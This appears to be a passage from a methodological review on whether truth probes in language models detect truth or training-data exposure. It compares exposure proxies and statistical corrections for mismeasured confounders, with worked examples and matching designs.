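A second test used 12 famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, with a median of 1,192 copies. The AUC was 0.83 against 10 one-word edits, with a wide interval of 0.65 to 0.98. When Nik Khah replaced the edits with 12 newly written modern sentences, the AUC rose to 0.94. The intervals overlap, so the rise is only suggestive, but the choice of comparison sentences may matter a good deal even when the famous lines stay the same.

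These tests compare different sentences, and sentences differ in more than exposure. Nik Khah's main design removes that problem by running the same sentence through two model families whose corpora contain it in different proportions. For each sentence, one computes two differences:

loss in OLMo 2 − loss in Pythia,

log(1 + copies in OLMo-mix-1124) − log(1 + copies in the Pile).

The sentence's length, fluency and plausibility affect both models, so they largely cancel in the first difference. If exposure lowers loss, the first difference should fall as the second difference rises.

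The subtraction does not remove one confounder. OLMo 2 might predict Melville's prose unusually well because of the general mix of its corpus, and *Moby Dick* might also happen to have unusually many copies in that corpus. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book. Over 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters (p = 0.016) and −0.065 for those with 12 to 13 billion (p = 0.067). Exposure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

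Comparing the averages of the six books instead gives correlations of −0.94 and −0.49. Pooling the data would have mixed this between-book pattern into the result and made the effect look much stronger. Nik Khah suspects that the pattern reflects how well each model family handles each author, because memorization should increase with model size and this correlation didn't, but six books are too few to confirm this.

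The last test is the most relevant to truth probes. Nik Khah compared 92 members with versions of the same sentences that had one word changed. The original had the lower loss in 92% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. The median gap was about 0.4 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. If memory of the original caused this gap, the gap should be larger for sentences with more copies. In the 1B and 7B models, it was about the same whether the original had a few copies or several hundred. In the 13B model, it rose from 0.33 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, but the intervals overlapped. The original word fits the sentence better than the substitute, which would explain the gap without memory.

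False statements in a truth-probe dataset are often one-word edits too. A higher loss on "Lyon is a city in Peru" than on "Lyon is a city in France" does not by itself establish that the model was exposed to the true sentence, because Nik Khah's result shows that such a gap can appear with hardly any contribution from exposure to the exact sentence. In a factual statement, one country fits better than another largely because the model knows the fact and associates the names.

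Nik Khah lists several reservations. The models stop at 13 billion parameters, and the two largest ran at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise and could hide an effect that grows with model size. The text is English literary prose from six books, plus 12 famous lines. Exact matching undercounts exposure, and no one deliberately inserted sentences into the training data. Some results also count against the study's argument. On the famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew from 0.55 in the 1B model to 0.79 in the 7B and 0.93 in the 13B. With all pairs pooled, the gap correlated with copy count only in the 13B model (0.206, p = 0.039), which Nik Khah calls "the first crack" in that argument. Models larger than 13B may therefore show an effect of exposure at ordinary copy counts.

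The study measures exposure to the exact sentence. Exposure to the entities in it can still have a large effect on loss, as the example of France and Tuvalu suggests. So a statement's mean log-probability may help a researcher estimate how common its names are, but at ordinary copy counts it is almost useless for estimating how often the model saw that sentence.

### Asking the model which entity is better known

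A third estimate comes from the model's answers. Mozafari and colleagues used two methods to ask the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B about the popularity of their 2,000 entities. In the direct method, they asked for a score from 0 to 1,000 three times and averaged the answers. In the pairwise method, they asked which of two entities is more popular, with a short justification, and took the majority of three answers.

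To turn the pairwise answers into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives each entity i a strength s_i such that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j),

and chooses the strengths that best fit the answers. These are the average Spearman correlations with exposure over the five types of entity, with page views for comparison.

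| Signal | All entities | 200 least exposed per type | 200 most exposed per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct scores, 7B | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct scores, 32B | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise judgments, 7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise judgments, 32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The sampling of extremes inflates the first column, as described earlier for page views, so 0.795 overstates how well the larger model's pairwise judgments track exposure. The other two columns are more informative, and in both, the pairwise judgments correlate better with exposure than page views do. Among rare entities, though, a correlation of 0.308 accounts for less than 10% of the variation in exposure ranks. The 32B model's pairwise judgments had a correlation of only 0.137 for rare people, compared with 0.481 for rare products.

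The prompts are about popularity, not frequency in text, so a model can answer using facts it has learned. If it has learned that a town is a national capital, it can infer that the town is well known even if the name is rare in the corpus. Asking for a justification in the pairwise prompt may encourage this kind of inference. Later training on instructions and human feedback could also shift the answers without changing pretraining exposure.

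Mozafari and colleagues compared every entity with every other of its type, but the Bradley–Terry model can work with far fewer comparisons as long as they link all the entities together. With 400 entities and 20 opponents for each, there are 4,000 pairs, or 12,000 prompts if the model answers three times for each pair. A pilot could show whether the ranking is stable with so few comparisons.

Like page views, these judgments concern one entity at a time, so they contain no information about pair exposure.

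### Counts predicted from representations

Merullo and colleagues found that frequent facts tend to have good linear relational embeddings, so they tested whether the quality of an embedding predicts how often its terms occur. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict either how often a fact's object occurs or how often its subject and object occur together.

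One version of the forest used only how well the model recalls the fact, measured by the log-probability of the correct answer after a few examples and by accuracy over five trials. The second version also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores from the linear embedding. On relations left out of training, the second version predicted object counts in OLMo-7B with an average error of 2.1 in natural logarithms (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) for the first.

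A researcher working with a closed corpus needs a predictor that works on models it wasn't fitted on. A regression on raw hidden states can't do this, because the dimensions of one model's hidden states don't correspond to those of another's. Faithfulness and causality mean the same thing in every model, so Merullo and colleagues could fit the forest on OLMo-7B and apply it to GPT-J, and vice versa. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

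| Input to the prediction | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Pair count, GPT-J | Pair count, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from linear embeddings | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log-probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count in the training data | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

For GPT-J's object counts, the linear scores succeed more than twice as often as guessing the average. In the other direction, the gain is 8 points, within the reported spread of about 12 to 17 points across runs. Log-probability features add little for OLMo, which weakens the case for log-probability as a measure of exposure.

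The pair results are worse, despite their higher accuracy. In OLMo, the linear scores are right 68% of the time, but guessing the same number for every pair is right 67% of the time, because most pair counts are close to the average on a logarithmic scale. That guess would be useless as a covariate, since a constant can't adjust for anything. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that pair counts are probably too hard to predict from these signals.

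Individual predictions can be far off even for objects. The forest estimated about 845,000 occurrences of "Portuguese", which occurs 561,000 times, and about 975,000 of the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times. The prediction also depends on the fact used to make it. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 when based on the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 when based on the fact that she is Prince Harry's, while the true count is 27,094. Averaging over several facts about the same object might reduce this error, although here the average would still be too low.

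Another internal measure, susceptibility, also gives only weak information about exposure to entity-answer pairs. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures it as how much a model's answer about an entity depends on information in the prompt. Susceptibility should be lower for facts that appeared often in pretraining. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it was lower for pairs whose entity and answer occur more often within 50 words of each other in the Pile, but the rank correlation was only −0.23.

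### When the covariate contains the answer

Adjusting for an inaccurate estimate of exposure from outside the model usually leaves some of the effect of exposure in place. Adjusting for an internal estimate can also remove the signal that the researcher is looking for, because the estimate comes from the same activations as the probe. If those activations encode whether a statement is true, the estimate may encode it too.

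The statement's log-probability is the clearest case. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and other studies worry that truth probes track likelihood, so adjusting for likelihood seems a natural safeguard. But "Lyon is a city in France" and "Lyon is a city in Peru" have the same tokens up to the last word. If each country is a single token, all the earlier terms cancel, and the difference in log-probability is

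log P(France | Lyon is a city in) − log P(Peru | Lyon is a city in).

This gap reflects the model's answer to the question of where Lyon is. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same kind of gap, between the capital a model has memorized and a wrong one named in the prompt, to find which one the model favors at each layer. *Not One Belief* cites a study in which calibrated token log-probabilities tracked correctness. Holding the gap fixed means comparing statements for which the model favors the truth to the same degree, so a probe that detects the model's knowledge should have little left to detect.

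A small calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that half the statements are true and that exposure has no relation to truth, so there is nothing to correct. Let K be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The probe's score is K plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.92. The statement's log-probability, suitably rescaled, is K plus independent noise of the same size. A regression of the probe's score on the log-probability then has a slope of 0.5. Subtracting half the log-probability from the score leaves

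0.5 × K + probe noise − 0.5 × log-probability noise.

The gap between true and false statements has fallen from 2 to 1, the noise has grown slightly, and the AUC is 0.74. Exposure explained none of the probe's success in this example, but a reader would conclude from these results that it explained much of it.

Adjusting for statement log-probability therefore supports a conclusion only if the probe keeps most of its AUC, which shows that it is detecting something besides likelihood. If the AUC collapses, the probe may have been tracking either likelihood or the knowledge that produced it. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the model was exposed to the sentence, because Nik Khah found only a faint trace of exposure.

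The other estimates carry this risk to different degrees. The log-probability of a name, computed without the statement, is the same for a true and a false statement about that entity, so it can't encode which one is true. The same goes for popularity judgments about single entities. Both become riskier when the labels record whether the model's own answers were right, because a model that has learned a lot about a person tends to rate that person as popular and to answer correctly. Predicted counts are riskier still, because they are based on measures of how well the model represents and recalls facts. A low predicted count may therefore mean only that the model never learned the fact.

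Before controlling for an internal estimate of familiarity, a researcher can test how well it separates true statements from false ones. The test requires a model with an open pretraining corpus and a set of true and false statements whose subjects, objects and subject-object pairs appear about equally often in that corpus. Preferably, the set also includes some false statements whose pair is more common than the true one, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A pure measure of exposure should have an AUC of about 0.5 or lower on this set. An estimate that reaches 0.8 is picking up the model's knowledge of which statements are true, so it shouldn't be used as an exposure control for a truth probe.

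## What an inaccurate proxy leaves uncorrected

Statements with the same page views can still differ in exposure, so adjusting a probe's result for page views doesn't fully control for exposure. If the true statements among them have more exposure than the false ones, a probe that detects only familiarity will still appear to detect truth. With a proxy as inaccurate as page views, this residual confounding can be most of the original confounding.

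*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. Their correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning 40% of their variance came from the actual temperature and the rest was error. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a false association remained 92% of the time.

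A proxy's reliability is the square of its correlation with what it measures. Page views correlate with exposure at about 0.5, by the rough estimate given earlier, so their reliability is about 0.25, lower than that of the heat ratings.

### A probe that detects only exposure

Suppose that in a dataset, log exposure has a correlation of 0.5 with truth and 0.8 with the probe's score. Suppose also that the score depends on truth only through exposure. The score's correlation with truth is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If half the statements are true, and the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with the same spread, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73.

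A researcher now adjusts for a proxy whose correlation with exposure is a. If the proxy's error is independent of everything else, the proxy correlates with truth at 0.5a and with the score at 0.8a. The partial correlation between score S and truth T, holding proxy P fixed, is

(r_ST − r_SP × r_TP) / √((1 − r_SP²)(1 − r_TP²)).

With these numbers it becomes

0.4 × (1 − a²) / √((1 − 0.64a²)(1 − 0.25a²)).

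The correct answer is 0, because exposure accounts for the whole association.

| Correlation of proxy with exposure | Reliability | Remaining correlation of score with truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Controlling for a proxy about as accurate as page views lowers the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.34. Lowering it to 0.20 would require a proxy that correlates with exposure at about 0.81.

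In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) derive the general form of this expression for linear relations and independent errors. They caution that their results don't extend readily to nonlinear models, which would include logistic regression. It is also doubtful that exposure has a linear effect, since the evidence on linear embeddings suggests that the effect levels off above a threshold. Fitting a straight line to a curved relation can leave some confounding even when the counts are perfect.

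A poor control is still usually better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) calls this the conventional wisdom and cites several proofs of it under particular assumptions. A noisy proxy can even remove all the confounding. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) points out that if doctors choose a treatment using an inaccurate measurement, controlling for that measurement is enough. Similarly, if a researcher used page views to choose the subjects of the true and false statements, and nothing else made exposure differ between the two groups, adjusting for page views is enough.

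### Large samples and strict thresholds

Collecting more statements makes the false result look more certain instead of correcting it. With the 0.75 proxy, the remaining correlation of 0.24 has a t-statistic of about 1.7 for 50 statements (not significant), 3.4 for 200 and 10.9 for 2,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard regression gives a significant association when the confounder fully explains it. The rate should be 5%. In their table, the predictor and the control variable are equally reliable.

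| Sample size | Correlation of confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

A stricter significance threshold produces fewer false positives, but it can increase the ratio of actual to expected false positives. *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing* gives an example from genetics, where researchers control for ancestry using imperfect measurements. False positives occurred 1.4 times as often as expected at a threshold of 0.05 and 4 times as often at 0.001. Reporting the size of the association doesn't avoid the problem either. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation was 0.01 and the average estimate was 0.22.

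Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives peak when reliability is moderate, a result that Zoh and colleagues trace to the assumption that the predictor and the control variable are equally reliable. When only the control variable contains error, the bias falls steadily as the proxy improves. Truth labels in a probe dataset usually contain few errors, so a better proxy should always help, even if it is only fairly good.

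### Error that depends on truth, rarity or the probe

If a proxy's error differs between true and false statements, the resulting bias can raise or lower the probe's scores for true statements relative to false ones. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 for each unit of log exposure and depends on nothing else. A search that misses half the mentions of true pairs but finds all mentions of false ones makes the log counts of the true pairs 0.7 too low. Among statements with equal counts, the true ones then have 0.7 more log exposure, so the probe scores them 0.7 higher. If the search instead misses half the mentions of false pairs, the probe scores the true statements 0.7 lower, which could hide a truth signal.

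Statisticians call such error differential, and researchers can't rule it out by collecting the proxy before they see the labels. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the example of a study that asks people about their family history of a disease before anyone falls ill. People with a strong family history may remember it more accurately and are also more likely to get the disease. The three also warn that sorting a continuous measure into categories can make independent error differential, which is a risk for studies that divide page views into bins.

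A proxy's average accuracy can also overstate how well it controls for exposure to rare facts. Page views, for example, track exposure much better among famous entities than among obscure ones. Suppose that page views can't distinguish an entity with 5 mentions from one with 50. If the obscure true statements in a dataset average 50 mentions and the obscure false ones average 5, adjusting for page views leaves the tenfold difference in place. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that linear calibration, a correction described below, requires error with a constant spread. Taking logarithms often makes the spread constant, but it can't recover differences in exposure that the proxy doesn't capture.

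Apart from any truth that an internal estimate may encode, its random error can also distort the result, because the probe draws on the same activations. In the constructed case, suppose an internal estimate correlates with exposure at 0.9. If the errors are independent, regressing the score on truth and the estimate gives truth a coefficient of 0.10, so the score rises by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the truth label. If the estimate's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the part of the score that exposure doesn't explain, the coefficient is 0.02. At a correlation of 0.8, it is −0.02. The coefficient is near zero because two biases happen to cancel, although it looks like the result of excellent control.

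### Correcting with true counts for a subset

The most dependable correction needs true counts for a random subset of the statements, called a validation subset. For an open-corpus model, these would be counts in which someone has checked the aliases, zeros and ambiguous names by hand. Quick automatic counts or page views can then serve as the proxy for the rest. The subset has to be random because statements that are easy to count probably have unusually accurate proxies.

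A researcher could analyze only the validation subset and ignore the rest. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a method called predict-then-debias that uses all the data. The researcher adjusts for the proxy in the statements without true counts, then analyzes the validation subset twice, once with the true counts and once with the proxy. The difference between the last two results estimates the bias and corrects the first:

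corrected estimate = proxy result outside the subset + (true-count result in the subset − proxy result in the subset).

If the three coefficients for truth are 0.32, 0.04 and 0.35, the corrected estimate is 0.32 + (0.04 − 0.35) = 0.01. The researcher can get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Kluger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the interval is valid however inaccurate the proxy is. They also describe how to weight the proxy results so that the interval is no wider than one based on the subset alone.

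Regression calibration is older and more common. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, explain it for medical studies, where the mismeasured variable is usually the one of interest, such as potassium intake. Applied to a probe, it has three steps:

1. In the validation subset, fit a regression that predicts log exposure from the proxy, the truth label and any other variables in the main analysis.
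2. Use this regression to predict log exposure for every statement.
3. Regress the probe's score on truth and predicted exposure, and bootstrap all three steps together.

The truth label must be in the first regression. In the constructed case with a proxy at 0.5, and with every variable in standard deviations, the correct prediction is

predicted exposure = 0.4 × proxy + 0.4 × truth.

Without calibration, regressing the score on the proxy and truth gives 0.32 × proxy + 0.32 × truth. This is 0.8 times the predicted exposure, so when predicted exposure replaces the proxy in the regression, the coefficient for truth is 0. If truth is left out of the regression that predicts exposure, the prediction is only a rescaled proxy, and the coefficient for truth stays at 0.32.

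Boe and colleagues recommend predicting the logarithm directly if the main analysis uses logarithms. They also recommend bootstrapping, generally with at least 1,000 samples, because standard software treats the predictions as known values and therefore gives standard errors that are too small. In their example of potassium intake and high blood pressure, the standard errors were too small by 11%. Unlike predict-then-debias, regression calibration also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the score beyond what exposure and truth provide, an assumption that internal estimates are likely to violate.

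A rough calculation for the constructed case shows that regression calibration isn't always worth using. With 2,000 statements, 200 true counts and a proxy at 0.5, the 95% interval for the truth coefficient is about ±0.14 with regression calibration and ±0.10 using only the 200 statements with true counts. Predict-then-debias with the best weighting gives about ±0.08. With such a weak proxy, careful counts for another hundred statements may help more than a more elaborate correction.

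### Correcting without true counts

Simulation-extrapolation needs only an estimate of the variance of the proxy's error. The researcher adds random noise to the proxy, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the existing error, and repeats the analysis about 100 times at each level. They then average the results at each level, fit a curve through the averages and extend it back to the point where the error would be zero.

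With the 0.75 proxy in the constructed case, the truth coefficient starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.24, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.30 as the noise increases. A quadratic curve through these values reaches about 0.11 at zero error, so simulation-extrapolation removes only about half the bias. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found a similar weakness in simulations where the error was in the main predictor. Simulation-extrapolation had a median bias of −19.0%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value a median of 85% of the time. Regression calibration, which can also work from the error variance alone, had a median bias of 0.8% and correct coverage, but it became unstable in linear models at a reliability of 0.2, which is close to the reliability of page views (about 0.25).

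The main advantage of simulation-extrapolation is that it works with almost any analysis, including AUCs within groups of similar statements. It is still an open question which method handles curved relations best. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a blinded simulation study to compare the methods.

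A researcher with several proxies can estimate their accuracy from how well they agree. A latent-variable model treats exposure as an unobserved quantity that influences every proxy, each with its own error. With three proxies, the first one's correlation with exposure is

√(r_12 × r_13 / r_23),

where r_12 is the correlation between the first and second proxies, and so on. Suppose that counts from another corpus, page views and Wikidata statement counts correlate with exposure at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, they correlate with one another at 0.375, 0.30 and 0.20, and the formula recovers 0.75 for the corpus counts.

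The proxies' errors are probably not independent, because page views and Wikidata statements both depend on what interests Wikipedia's readers and volunteers. If this raises the correlation between the two proxies from 0.20 to 0.50, the model's estimate of the correlation between page views and exposure is 0.79, when the true value is 0.5. The proxies should therefore come from sources that are as different as possible.

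Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models but show that these models need much more data. They calculated that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 under strong confounding, a study needs a sample of about 200 if the control variable is perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability is 0.8, and 2,300 if its reliability is 0.4.

### How accurate the proxy must be

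When nobody knows how accurate a proxy is, the researcher can calculate how accurate it would have to be for the conclusion to hold. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. For a probe and a single proxy, this requires only the three observed correlations among score, truth and proxy. If the proxy's correlation with exposure is a, dividing the proxy's correlations with score (r_SP) and truth (r_TP) by a gives the correlations exposure would have with each. Substituting these into the partial correlation formula gives the corrected result.

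Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.6 between score and truth, 0.4 between score and page views, and 0.25 between truth and page views.

| Assumed correlation of page views with exposure | Corrected correlation of score with truth |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 0.408 | 0 |

The first row is the standard adjustment, which assumes that page views measure exposure perfectly. The corrected correlation reaches zero when a² = r_SP × r_TP / r_ST, which is 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.167 here, so a ≈ 0.41. If the interval for a is 0.4 to 0.6, as in the earlier example of a check on 200 entities, the truth signal is probably real, but exposure could still explain all of it. Values of a below 0.4 are impossible because they would imply a correlation above 1 between score and exposure.

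This calculation assumes independent error. A study that uses an internal estimate of exposure, or a search that may work better for true statements, would also need to vary how much the proxy's error depends on whether a statement is true.

### Carrying a calibration to a closed model

A researcher studying a closed model can't count how often a validation subset of items appears in its corpus. An equation that calibrates page views against OLMo's training data may not hold for the closed model. Boe and colleagues warn that a calibration from one study applies to another only if the true values and the other variables have the same joint distribution in both, even when both measure the proxy in the same way.

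A constant ratio between the counts in the two corpora does little harm, but a difference in the range of exposure can do a lot. Let b be the share of a difference in the proxy, among statements with the same label, that reflects a real difference in exposure. b is 0.5 when exposure and error have equal variance. The correct value of b falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 in a dataset of mostly famous entities where the variance of exposure is a quarter as large and the error variance is unchanged.

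If the calibration uses b, the correct value is b′, and nothing else differs, the adjustment leaves a fraction 1 − b′/b of the confounding. Using 0.5 when the correct value is 0.2 leaves 60% of it, while the uncalibrated proxy would leave 80%. Using 0.2 when the correct value is 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, a bias 1.5 times as large as the original confounding and in the opposite direction.

Calibrating on the same statements avoids the difference in range, but the two corpora may still cover the facts differently. A closed corpus may include licensed books or newer text, or repeat reference works several times. Internal estimates are even harder to transfer, because the relationship between a name's log-probability and its popularity varies with model size and probably with the tokenizer. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises researchers with an external validation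 sample to compare its population closely with the study's, and suggests weighting or sensitivity analysis when they differ.

Pair counts from an open corpus are a better proxy for a closed model. If they agreed with that model's training corpus as well as open corpora agree with one another (0.87 to 0.97), the constructed probe's remaining correlation would be between 0.04 and 0.15. The sensitivity analysis should also include values of a below 0.87, in case the agreement is weaker.

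## Matching and stratifying statements by exposure

A researcher can control for exposure by comparing true and false statements with similar exposure, instead of correcting the probe's result with an equation. Matching pairs each false statement with a true one of similar exposure and drops any left unpaired. Stratification keeps all the statements, sorts them into bins by exposure, and compares true with false only within each bin. Neither method assumes that exposure affects the probe's score linearly.

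### A probe that fails inside both groups

Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, and 400 of the true ones and 100 of the false ones are familiar to the model. A probe labels 90% of familiar statements and 10% of unfamiliar ones as true, whether or not they are true.

| Group | True statements | Of these, called true | False statements | Of these, called false | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
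|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 400 | 360 | 100 | 10 | 74% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 10 | 400 | 360 | 74% | 50% |
| All | 500 | 370 | 500 | 370 | 74% | 74% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements that the probe labels true and the share of false statements that it labels false. It is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50% among familiar statements and (10% + 90%) / 2 = 50% among unfamiliar ones, so the probe does no better than chance in either group. Over the whole dataset, both shares are 370/500, so balanced accuracy is 74%.

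Ordinary accuracy stays at 74% even within the groups because each group contains mostly one label. Calling every familiar statement true would be right 80% of the time. The F1 score also depends on the mix of labels. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for deciding whether two company names belong to one corporate family, has bins with 97.3% and 10.2% positive cases. A classifier that always answers yes scores an F1 of 98.6 in the first and 18.5 in the second. AUC and balanced accuracy don't depend on the mix of labels, so they are safer to report by bin.

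To get one figure for the whole dataset, a researcher can average the AUCs of the bins, weighting each by its number of true statements times its number of false ones. The result is the chance that the probe ranks a true statement above a false one from the same bin. For yes-or-no answers, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the bins into one figure. In the example, with the groups pooled, the odds of the answer "true" are 370/130 for true statements and 130/370 for false ones, an odds ratio of 8.1. Within each group the odds ratio is 1, so the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is also 1. The drop is usually smaller in real data. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) tested a rule for picking out reliable answers and found an odds ratio of 5.04 with its datasets pooled and 3.39 when stratified by dataset.

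Matching leads to the same conclusion on the example but uses less data. It keeps 100 statements of each kind in each group, 400 in all, and the probe classifies 200 of them correctly. For a probe that produces continuous scores and performs at chance, the 95% interval for the AUC is about ±0.057 with matching and ±0.045 with stratification, which uses all 1,000 statements.

### From counts to a matched set

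Exposure is a count rather than a label, so real data need a few more steps:

1. Count the chosen exposure for every statement and take log(1 + count).
2. Plot the logarithms for true and false statements on the same axis.
3. Discard ranges that contain only true or only false statements.
4. Match each false statement to a true one within a set distance, or sort the statements into bins.
5. Check that exposure no longer predicts the label.
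6. Train and test the probe on what remains.

The third step can remove most of a dataset. Suppose the true pairs have counts from 20 to 1 million and the false pairs from 0 to 2,000. If only 120 true and 60 false statements fall between 20 and 2,000, the researcher can form at most 60 matches, and the interval for the AUC widens to about ±0.10. True and false statements usually overlap well in subject exposure but poorly in pair exposure, because few false pairs appear often.

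For the fourth step, a distance of 0.7 in natural logarithms lets matched counts differ by up to a factor of two. If true statements are generally more exposed, the remaining differences won't cancel out, because most true statements will be matched with a slightly less exposed partner.

The usual balance check is the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Many analysts accept values below 0.1. A more direct check for a probe study is the AUC obtained by using exposure as the truth score. With normally distributed log counts, a standardized difference of 0.1 gives an AUC of 0.53. If every match above were off by the full factor of two in the same direction and the standard deviation were 2.5, exposure alone would give an AUC of 0.58. A probe AUC of 0.60 on that set would therefore be very weak evidence that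 the probe detects truth.

The same check applies to variables that were not matched. As shown earlier, matching on pair exposure alone leaves the false statements with more famous names. Wording can also predict the label, and matching on exposure would not fix that. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the text and recovered the labels of HaluEval QA, a common hallucination benchmark, with an AUC of 0.973.

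### Designs that balance the names

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset of about 1.15 million statements by swapping only the object, which keeps subject exposure equal. Each subject gets one true object and one false object that is correct for some other subject of the same relation. In "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", for example, the object becomes "United States Marine Corps". They also sampled subjects from each tenth of the fame distribution so that famous ones would not dominate, and tested on relations absent from training. With a million labels, their probe of all layers reached an AUC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.94 on the largest (72 billion).

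The pair's exposure might explain those scores, though the subject's fame can't. Spelling is also a clue in two of the test relations. A classifier given only the text of one statement reached 0.85 on people's given names, where the true answer often resembles the full name.

When a true and a false statement share a subject, the object of either one may still have had more exposure. Abdallah and colleagues kept each question and its correct answer fixed and changed only the popularity of the wrong options. In EntityQuestions, one of their sources, 53% of the correct answers scored below 0.1 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who fills the false statements with well-known names could therefore make them more familiar than the true ones, and a probe that tracks familiarity would score below 0.5.

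Drawing false objects at random from other subjects' true objects reduces the imbalance in how often each object appears in true and false statements, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose "United States" is the true object for 40% of subjects. It can't be the false object for those subjects, and the other 60% draw it about 40% of the time, so it appears in roughly 24% of false statements. The probe can still gain accuracy by treating a very common country as a sign of truth. An exact swap, like the earlier one between Paris and Madrid, removes the imbalance and is possible unless one object belongs to more than half the subjects.

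Negation can also balance the pair. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and a second set with "not" inserted. Each city-country pair, whether Lyon and France or Lyon and Peru, then appears in one true and one false statement, so any score that depends only on the names has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the combined set. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

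Negating statements is probably the easiest way to control for pair exposure, but it also requires the model to process the negation. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements points the opposite way for negated ones, as expected if it tracked how closely the names are associated. The directions align only in later layers. Even there, a model might get the right answer from the association and the word "not" alone. Testing for that still requires false statements with common pairs, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

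### How many bins

When bins are wide, true and false statements in the same bin can still differ in exposure. If log exposure is normally distributed and the two classes have slightly different means, sorting the statements into two equal-sized bins removes about 64% of the difference. Three bins remove 79%, five remove 90% and ten remove 96%. With more than ten, bins start to have too few statements. Sixty false statements spread over ten bins average only six per bin, and a bin with no false statements contributes nothing to the comparison. A researcher can detect bins that are too wide by computing the AUC of exposure inside each one, or by splitting each bin in half and checking whether the probe's AUC falls again.

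Published results by popularity mostly use two or three wide bins. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates from hidden states how uncertain each span of a model's text is. On biographies, its AUC was 0.953 for people with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. The detector works within both groups, so differences in fame between them can't explain its success. But the lower group puts people with 50 views together with people with 9,000, so familiarity could still matter within it.

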